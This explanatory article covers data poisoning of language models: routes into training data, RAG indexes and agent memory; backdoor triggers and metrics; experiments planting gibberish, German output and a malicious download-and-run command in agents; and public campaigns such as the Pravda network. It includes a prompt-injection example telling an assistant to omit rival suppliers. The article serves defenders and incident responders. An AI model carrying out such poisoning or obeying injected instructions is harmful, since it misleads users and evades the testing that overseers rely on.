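# Data poisoning of language models: how it works, and how incident responders are taught to handle it

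## What is data poisoning, and where can it enter a language model?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data that a machine-learning model learns from or looks up, in order to change how the model behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the practice, which predates chatbots, to early work on spam filters and computer worm detectors. In one early attack, researchers wrote "spam" training examples full of words found in legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail.

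Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, have the same weakness on a larger scale. They produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and they learn to do so from more text than any team of people could read.

### Four ways in

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers collect text, mostly from the web, and train the model to predict each next token. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) may need 11 trillion tokens, which is why developers scrape so many sources. This produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training, describes it as "knowledge without behavior" because it has absorbed a great deal but can do very little with it on request.

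Outsiders can get text into pretraining data by publishing it on a website that the crawler visits. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) identifies another route, which is adding text to other people's pages, for example in comments. An earlier experiment poisoned Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern corpus. Most of the rest come from the open web, which is much harder to vet.

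Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of requests paired with good answers. Preference tuning may follow. In this step, people or a small model that imitates their preferences compare answers, and training makes the main model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems, and training makes successful attempts more likely. According to *What Broke & Why*, builders of agents often skip preference tuning.

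Fine-tuning datasets are smaller than web data and are deliberately selected, so they are harder for attackers to reach, but they still rely on strangers. Organisations typically get their instruction data from crowdsourcing or open-source communities and have trouble vetting it, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Preference tuning may deliberately recruit many human raters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility of an attacker among outside contractors, but adds that researchers know less about how practical this would be than about poisoning through the web.

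After training, the model's parameters stay fixed, and it has no information about later events or a company's private files. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system cuts documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in a vector index. It converts each question in the same way, then gives the model the question along with the passages whose numbers are closest. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, a user asks a financial assistant for a firm's net income in one quarter, and the model answers from two documents that the system retrieves about that quarter's results. Anyone who can edit those documents can change the answer. In many organisations that includes everyone with access to a shared drive or an internal wiki, and sometimes anyone who can submit a support ticket. *RAG Poisoning*,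 an entry in ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, describes an attacker placing a manipulated document somewhere that the system indexes.

An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results. Some agents save notes from one job to consult in the next, which gives attackers another store to poison. An attacker may not need write access to these notes. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes how a prompt can get the model itself to save the attacker's instructions or preferences, which then shape its later work.

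These four routes fall into two groups for cleanup. Poison from pretraining or post-training is spread through the model's parameters, so there is no individual sentence in them to find and delete. Poison in a vector index or an agent's memory remains a record that an administrator can find, read and remove.

### What the attacker wants

Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning by its aim. Availability poisoning makes the model perform worse in general, as with the spam filter. It is the easiest kind to notice because the usual performance figures fall.

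Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a small set of inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, an attacker can teach a language model a false maximum dose for a drug while its other answers about that drug remain sound. The attacker then needs to do nothing more, because any user who asks for the maximum dose gets the false answer. A tester who asked would get it too, but has no obvious reason to pick that question out of millions.

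A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers first built one in 2017, in an image classifier that gave the attacker's chosen label to any picture carrying a small patch. In language models, the trigger can be a word, an odd string, a topic or a circumstance. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two triggers on agents that run commands on a computer in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. The victim's own request can contain such a path, so the attacker needs no further access to the system. The agents responded even to paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data.

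The aims can overlap. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which damages availability, but it stays hidden until somebody supplies the trigger.

### Measuring a backdoor

In another of their experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and they scored it with three measures. Suppose a tester gives such a model 100 prompts of each kind and gets these (invented) results:

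| 100 prompts each | Stays in English | Switches to German | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 6 | 94 | Attack success rate: 94% |
| Without the trigger | 99 | 1 | Clean accuracy: 99% |
| With a similar but wrong trigger | 97 | 3 | Near-trigger accuracy: 97% |

The attack success rate measures how often the model switches behavior, and the other two rates measure how often it answers normally, so an attacker wants all three to be high. A harmless model would score about 0%, 100% and 100%. Only the first row clearly separates the two models, and a tester can't fill it in without knowing the trigger. The third row shows how narrow the backdoor is. A score of 97% means that a tester who guesses almost the right trigger will usually see nothing wrong.

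An ordinary quality test consists of prompts from the second row. If the trigger appears by chance in one of every 10,000 everyday prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of containing it, and one bad answer would lower the score by a tenth of a percentage point. In experiments, ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. Hu and colleagues compared poisoned and clean models of 4 billion parameters on standard benchmarks after pretraining, and the poisoned models averaged 58.5% while the clean ones averaged 58.3%. On a held-out set of ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned agents produced the planted command in 0.0% of samples.

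The test result also depends on when in training the model is tested. Hu and colleagues put poison in the pretraining data, at 0.1% of the corpus, and kept all the post-training data clean. The backdoor barely showed immediately after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format the test used. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught it the format, and the 4-billion-parameter model's attack success rate with the file-path trigger was then 92.0%. It was 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* remarks that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes." By the same logic, it cannot discourage one, which may partly explain why the backdoor survived. If no clean training task contains the trigger, the model never produces the planted command in training, so the command is never penalized.

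Figures like these need care because papers measure success differently. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the planted command, because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attack needs to work only once. But a model that misbehaved on one attempt in ten, independently each time, would score about 97% by this measure. Even with such generous scoring, the rare-character trigger reached only 10.5% in the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which trigger produced it.

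The terminology is also unsettled. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that researchers use "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to detect and for attacks that alter only a small fraction of the data. They prefer the term "clean performance" to "clean accuracy" because accuracy, strictly speaking, applies only to models that sort inputs into classes.

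### Poisoning and its neighbours

Prompt injection is the attack most closely related to data poisoning. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel, as text, so a sentence in a document can work as a command. When a third party plants such a sentence in material the model will read, the attack is called indirect prompt injection. It doesn't require training the model, and by itself it lasts only as long as the text is in the model's context.

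The boundary is hardest to draw when one page contains both false information and instructions to the model. For example, a company's support assistant might index its suppliers' web pages. Somebody edits one page to list a pump's warranty as ten years instead of two, and adds a line telling the assistant to leave other suppliers out of its answers. A customer then asks about the pump, and the system retrieves the page. The false warranty figure does damage even when the model works as designed and answers from the document, whereas the added line does damage only if the model treats retrieved text as a command.

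Sources classify this page differently. Vassilev and colleagues' glossary uses "data poisoning" only for training data, and they classify the poisoning of a RAG knowledge base as indirect prompt injection. MITRE calls it RAG poisoning, and under its definition the same content can contain both false information and injected instructions. The software-security foundation OWASP, in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, extends the term to data that a system converts into vectors. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) also counts corrupting memory and retrieval stores as poisoning.

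The broader usage is more practical for a defender. Under it, planting the page is poisoning, and the line addressed to the assistant is a prompt injection that the poisoned page delivers. The distinction affects the repair, because a filter that strips out instructions might catch the added line but would leave the false warranty in place. Deleting the page from the index stops both, but if the line had told an agent to save something to memory, the saved note needs to be deleted too. If a crawler had already collected the page for a model's pretraining, deleting it from the index would not affect that model. If the customer had pasted the page into a chat that keeps no memory, there would be an injection but no poisoning, because nothing would have entered a store.

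Performance can also slip without an attack, through drift, when the world changes and the inputs stop resembling the training data. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, offers the rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attacker. This is reasonable for availability poisoning but a poor guide to other kinds. The same guidance lists a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and that change would be abrupt. A backdoor may cause no visible change until the trigger arrives.

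Malicious code in a model file is an ordinary computer security problem. Some models are distributed as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when opened, and OWASP warns that attackers can hide malware in them. Such code attacks the computer that loads the file, regardless of how the model would answer. Either problem can occur without the other. A file with no executable code can still contain a backdoored model, so a malware scan cannot rule out poisoning. Nor does a scan help against what Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and supplies a model that already has the behaviour.

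### The vocabulary of incident response

Incident response is the work of finding, limiting and repairing the damage when somebody compromises a computer system, and many teams write the steps down in advance in a playbook. NIST's current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses the US legal definition of an incident, which covers anything that unlawfully jeopardises, or is about to jeopardise, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. A poisoned index meets this definition because it has lost its integrity, even if no customer has yet had a wrong answer. Containment means stopping the incident from spreading, which in the pump example means blocking the page from retrieval or taking the assistant offline. Eradication means removing the cause and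 closing the way in, so the team deletes the page and any copies or saved notes that came from it, and changes the rule that let outside pages into the index unchecked. Recovery means returning the system to normal service and confirming that it works, often from a known-good version, a saved copy that there is reason to believe predates the attack. Nelson and colleagues tell teams to check backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them. Somebody can read the documents in an index, but the most readily available check for a saved copy of a model is a quality test, which a backdoored model can pass.

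## Can an outsider get poisoned text into training data, and has anyone done it?

Most research on poisoning starts with the bad data already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could put it there, both of which worked against datasets then in wide use.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

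Many large collections of captioned images are lists of web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites, often years after the list was compiled. By then, some site owners have stopped paying for their domain names. A stranger can buy a lapsed domain and serve a different image from the same address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the replacement.

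At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of links to about 400 million images. To see whether people still downloaded from such old lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they returned only an error page. In a simulation on their own machines, swapping 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

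The other method matters more for language models because it works on text. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and publishes regular snapshots for download. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit stays in a snapshot permanently if it is live when the snapshot process reaches the article. The process goes through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that well-timed edits could get into the snapshots of 6.5% of English articles. Across other language editions, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. These estimates are cautious in that they assume only one attempt per article, but limits on rapid editing and bans on misbehaving users would probably keep a real attacker below them.

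Some of this has since improved. Swapped images can be caught with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the file that no longer matches if anything in the file changes. Six of the datasets now publish hashes, and the most popular download tool can check them. The check also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing, so it can discard much of a dataset. Only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset matched their originals. Three datasets released after the warning had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested visiting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that editors' corrections could go in. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

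They also checked whether anyone had already used the expired-domain trick by looking for domains that had changed hands and then begun to serve different images. They found one in the older of two datasets, where the new owner was a speculator showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

An attack through the rest of the web is harder to plan, because the attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will crawl, and the developer then discards most of them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how much planted text would get through. The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text used for pretraining, and looked for comment sections. They replaced real comments with short planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, on their own copies of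 those pages. Then they ran the pages through the text extraction and filtering used for Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset.

Their survival rates, applied to 100,000 crawled pages, work out like this:

| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Crawled | 100,000 |
| Has a comment section | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives conversion to plain text | about 2,440 |
| Page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | about 700 |
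| Page passes the English-language filter | about 280 |
| Page passes the quality filter | about 130 |

So roughly 0.13% of pages would carry the poison into the training data. The filters remove most pages, but they evaluate each page as a whole and mostly reject it for reasons unrelated to the comment. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, and the researchers found no significant effect from the swap.

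At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to land 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in experiments by Souly and colleagues. That count includes pages with no comment section. An attacker would skip those, which leaves about 6,300 comments to post. But the estimate also understates the work, because it treats every comment section as open to strangers, although many sites screen for spam or require a login, and it counts a long page with one short planted comment as a whole poisoned document. The researchers posted only to test sites on their own machines, and another developer's crawler or filters could give a quite different rate.

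Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed completely. Scripts load them after the page opens, and Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts, so the archived copy has an empty slot where the ad would be.

Poisoned text in the training data doesn't necessarily change the finished model. The same researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing a small amount of material that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without poison and 71.5% of the time when poison made up 0.1% of the training text. After fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data, the rate was 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for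 the unpoisoned one. Larger models kept less of the bias than smaller ones.

Hu and colleagues found the reverse with their file-path backdoor, which survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. Perhaps ordinary chat training weakens a general leaning because many of its examples bear on that leaning, while none contain a rare trigger. This is a guess, because the two groups also wrote their poison differently and measured different things.

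Some developers now have a model rewrite crawled text before they train on it, which can filter out some poison. In the same study, rewriting removed the poison from odd-looking text, such as gibberish attacks, but kept the meaning of about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

### Sabotage in the open

A few people are now trying to poison training data for real. In January 2026 an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, which gives website owners links to hide in their pages so that AI crawlers collect an endless supply of computer code with deliberate logic errors. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports a member's claim to The Register that participants work for major US AI companies. The stated aim on the project's website is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." At least one outside programmer has built on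 it with *Miasma*, a free program that traps scrapers in a loop of pages filled with Poison Fountain's data.

Nobody has shown that any of this has harmed a model. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the people behind Poison Fountain take encouragement from research in which small amounts of poison had large effects. But that research mostly concerns narrow changes such as backdoors, while Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse across the board, and large models tolerate a good deal of random error in their data. A developer can also download the poisoned code from the public links and train a filter on it.

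### Propaganda written for crawlers

States and their contractors have more money and patience. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Kremlin material in many languages, now usually called the Pravda network. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual model, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to fill training data than to win human readers. The model's developers therefore removed the network's sites, along with other domains under EU sanctions, from their Russian-language training data. As far as they knew, no developer had done such filtering before.

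The Pravda network's purpose is inferred from its behaviour, but leaked documents describe the plans of another Russian operation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor, planned Wikipedia-style sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to shape how people and chatbots understand politics. One project aimed at Germany called for about 200,000 web pages, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the investigation, *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). The agency got at least three wiki-style sites running before the hosting company blocked them.

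404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes an effort similar to Russia's and cites a $900,000 invoice for developing it on Israel's behalf, but the project targets search results rather than training data.

Most popular chatbots can search the web while they answer, so a chatbot that repeats a story from one of these campaigns, such as Pravda, may have learned it in training or found it through search. Blocking the site helps only if the story came from search.

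*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, is one of the few audits to look at training data directly. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier. This is still a tiny share, since a single monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion items.

The lab also tested what a model had learned by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and letting it continue. It used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, without chat training. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT that made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the lab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although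 the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, had reached the archive without their content, for the same reason that advertisements do.

The lab could not run this test for Pravda, because the model's knowledge stops in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. DFRLab still wrote that the archived pages "will almost certainly skew" future models on Russian foreign policy. The evidence shows only that propaganda is in the archive and that some of it is in one model's parameters. It doesn't show whether the model would assert the claim to someone who simply asked about laboratories in Ukraine.

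### What chatbot audits can tell

Auditors have put such questions to finished chatbots, and their results vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated Pravda's false claims in about a third of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025 and found that only 5% of 416 answers supported the disinformation. Eight percent cited Pravda sites, and most of those cast doubt on the claim.

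Nearly all those citations came in response to narrow questions on which little reliable reporting existed. The researchers blame these "data voids" rather than a successful attack on training. They are probably right that live search explains the citations, but their title contrasts information gaps with manipulation too sharply, because someone who fills a gap with false pages, expecting chatbots to find them, is poisoning what the chatbots retrieve.

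In the largest audit, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro automatically generated questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, according to their later article, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). Fewer than 10% of answers matched the Kremlin's narratives even when the questions came from its propaganda, and the share was lower still for questions from ordinary news.

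Studies that asked different questions found much worse results. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian outlet and found that roughly one in six supported or amplified those claims. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose topics that mainstream media had barely covered, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers.

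These numbers are compatible, because the propaganda seldom appears in answers about the war in general but often appears in answers about obscure invented scandals. None of the audits isolates the effect of training, though. That would require testing models trained before and after the false pages appeared on the same questions, with search switched off.

### Has poison changed a deployed model?

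The closest thing to a confirmed effect through training involves Chinese state media, and it may not be poisoning. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared news articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state with CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. They found matching text in 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of them.

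Widely used commercial models completed distinctive phrases from this material between 3% and almost 10% of the time, which suggests they had trained on it. The researchers also gave a small open model further training on 6,400 state-scripted articles. When asked in Chinese about China's government, it then gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Commercial models also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English. No single finding is decisive, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge, but together they are good evidence that state media has shifted deployed models' answers. The researchers believe the effect has been unintentional so far, with models picking up text that Chinese officials wrote for Chinese readers.

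An older case did involve hostile intent. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours because trolls had led it to post offensive messages. The trolls did this by talking to the bot rather than planting text for a crawler.

| Case | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Expired domains | Demonstrated in research, on image datasets |
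| Edits timed to Wikipedia snapshots | Demonstrated in research, from past edit records |
| Planted comments | Demonstrated in research, by simulation |
| Poison Fountain | Attempted in public; effect unknown |
| Pravda network | Attempted in public, though its aim is inferred; pages are in Common Crawl, effect on training untested |
| Social Design Agency's wiki sites | Attempted in public; host blocked at least three |
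| Tay | Confirmed change to a deployed chatbot, through conversation |
| Chinese state media | Probable change to deployed models, apparently unintended |

As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone planting text on the web to change a language model and succeeding in changing one that people use. Attackers also have other methods, such as uploading poisoned datasets and models to sharing sites.

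How reassuring that is depends on the kind of poison. Propaganda is meant to affect answers to questions people really ask, so an auditor who asks them has a fair chance of seeing it. A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test, as the agents built by Hu and colleagues did. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data either. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) had to use odd entries in GPT-4o's vocabulary to estimate how polluted its Chinese data was, with no way to check the estimate.

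To take invented numbers, suppose a security team thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has poisoned its model. A clean audit would lower that chance to about 1% if the suspected poison is propaganda that the audit would catch nine times in ten, but only to 9.9% if it is a backdoor that the audit would catch one time in a hundred.

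## How many poisoned documents does it take to change a pretrained model?

An attacker who plants text on the web can choose how many pages to plant, but not how much clean text a developer trains on with them. So it matters whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which becomes a lot of text as models grow because developers train larger models on more data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters would train on 260 billion tokens. A 0.1% share would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used in their experiments, where 250 were enough to poison a model.

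### Gibberish on cue

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, following the Chinchilla rule, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, so a model that learned to continue such documents would produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, which change chance details of training, for a total of 72 models.

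They then had the models continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, which measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents produced a rise of more than 200 at every model size, while the attack failed at every size with 100.

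The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens given to the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion given to the largest. The attack still worked when the poison rate fell by a factor of more than 20. In the runs with half and double data, which held model size constant, a fourfold difference in clean text also made little difference to how many poisoned documents the attack needed.

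Nobody has measured the exact threshold. Of the three counts tested, 250 was the smallest that worked. In charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, the gibberish appeared after a model had seen between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. For the two largest models, it began at around 100 to 125, so the runs with 100 documents may have fallen just short of the threshold.

It is also unclear whether documents are the right thing to count. The poisoned documents were all built the same way, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of the amount of poisoned text. Anthropic points out that an attacker who was sure of getting one web page into the data could make that page longer.

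### Switching to German

To plant the backdoor that switches a model from English to German, Souly and colleagues used a method that takes less compute. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, published copies saved throughout training, so the researchers could start from the copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter model saved halfway through pretraining and add poison from there. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate.

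The way the poison was spread mattered somewhat. Models train in batches, which are groups of examples processed together before each adjustment of the parameters. When the researchers packed more poison into each batch, the model needed more poisoned samples in total. They suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, so extra poison in the same batch is partly wasted. This is unlikely to hold back a real attacker, whose documents would be thinly scattered. But scattering the poison too thinly may weaken it, at least in fine-tuning. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean data made little difference to the effect of 1,500 poisoned examples but weakened the effect of 500.

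Souly and colleagues also tested whether a model already trained on a lot of clean text is harder to poison. They took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 batches in its full training run, and trained each copy on batches made up entirely of poison. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches. At 1,024 samples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned samples, far more than 250. The required number depends heavily on the set-up, and all-poison batches are an inefficient way to train the behaviour, so this result doesn't prove that German output is harder to plant than gibberish.

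The backdoor faded slowly when training continued on clean data. In one test, five poisoned batches at the very end of pretraining left a backdoor whose success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each further equal drop took several times as much clean training as the one before. Backdoors planted with different mixtures of clean and poisoned batches faded at different speeds, although all started with success rates close to 100%. The researchers compared only three mixtures and drew no rule from them.

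Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for strings that only resembled the trigger. With clean training, this error quickly became rarer, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. This helps an attacker whose poison arrives early in training, because a narrower backdoor is harder to find.

### Planting a command in an agent

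Gibberish and German are easy to measure but would do limited harm. Hu and colleagues tried to plant something much more dangerous, a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's computer. The attacker can change the script at any time without altering the model again.

The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were trained from scratch using the architecture of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. Each was trained on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Post-training on clean data then turned each model into an agent that works at the command line. The results below are for the finished agents, averaged over three random seeds.

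| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with the command in at least one of 32 tries | Share of single tries with the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path with a company's name | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path with a company's name | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path with a company's name | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| String of rare characters | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| String of rare characters | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
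| String of rare characters | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try measure makes the attack look more reliable than it is. On a single try, the largest agent issued the attacker's command about half the time with the file-path trigger and about one time in 55 with the rare string.

Some prompts are also much more vulnerable than others, which the 32-try measure doesn't show. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance on every try, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. On those prompts the agent issued the command in about 17% of tries, and on the rest it never did. An investigator who reran one of the vulnerable prompts once would still have about a five in six chance of not seeing the command.

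The gap between the two triggers may be partly due to the test prompts. For the file-path trigger, the prompts were requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything, so the attacker's command was a less plausible answer. The poison still caused the models to produce the command, because models trained without it never did so on either set of prompts.

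Chance also had a large effect. The three 1.7-billion-parameter agents with the file-path trigger differed only in their random seed, yet one produced the command at least once on 24.4% of prompts and another did so on 83.5%.

### Stating a rule or showing an example

All the figures in the table come from poisoned documents that state a rule. These documents are written as ordinary technical prose, such as changelogs or forum answers, and mention in passing that the trigger calls for the command. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that demonstrate the behaviour through made-up conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command.

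Demonstrations worked far less well than stated rules. In the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, the file-path trigger produced the command at least once on 3.2% of prompts with demonstrations and 92.7% with stated rules. With the rare string, the figures were 0.0% and 10.5%, respectively.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a model picks up a habit of responding from demonstrations, which clean chat training can overwrite, but learns a stated rule more like a fact, which clean training never corrects. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the rule documents came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, and variety may help poison to generalise. That difference seems unlikely to account for a gap of almost 90 percentage points.

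The gibberish documents in the earlier study were demonstrations too, and 250 of them were enough. But Souly and colleagues tested those models on text much like the poison, without post-training them first. The agents, by contrast, had to recognise the trigger in a chat format that none of the poisoned conversations had used. Demonstrations may work well only when the model is later used in much the same format.

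### Why 250 is not a general figure

Hu and colleagues describe their poison mainly as a rate, which makes 0.1% look small. They report that 2,500 of their rule-stating documents make up 0.0005% of the corpus. At the same average length, 0.1% comes to about 500,000 documents. Their method of generating the documents gives the same total, since they covered 20 subject areas with 500 topics each and wrote up each topic in 50 styles.

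| | Gibberish experiment | Agent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 250 | About 500,000 |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | About 100 million |
| Poison rate | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | 0.1% |
| Training tokens | 20 per parameter | 100 billion at every size |
| Planted behaviour | Random text | One exact command |
| Stage tested | During and after pretraining | After clean post-training |
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |

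The agent experiment used about 2,000 times as many poisoned documents and 240 times as much poisoned text. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with one training run for each setting. With 250 documents, the finished agents never produced the command in any of five runs across the three model sizes, with roughly 32,000 tries per run.

Those 250 documents were only about 200 tokens each, however, so they held an eighth as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. A fairer comparison is with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. At that dose, when prompts contained the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in 0.07% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. Smaller models given the same number of documents scored 0.1% or less on the 32-try measure. Hu and colleagues are right that the backdoor survived at this dose in their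 largest model, but it rarely worked.

The experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most. An exact command may be harder to learn than gibberish. Post-training may also remove backdoors planted by a small amount of poison. The gibberish models never went through post-training, and in a separate test Souly and colleagues nearly erased the German backdoor by training on examples that contradicted it. They leave open how much poison more complex behaviours require, and the agent results suggest that the amount can be much larger. Defenders can reasonably treat the 250-document result as a warning that tiny amounts of poison can matter, but it isn't a safe estimate of what every attack requires.

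### Poison without a trigger

Some attackers would rather change what a model tells everyone. In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues tested this by planting false medical claims in the Pile, a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, poisoning 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises the study for US health professionals.

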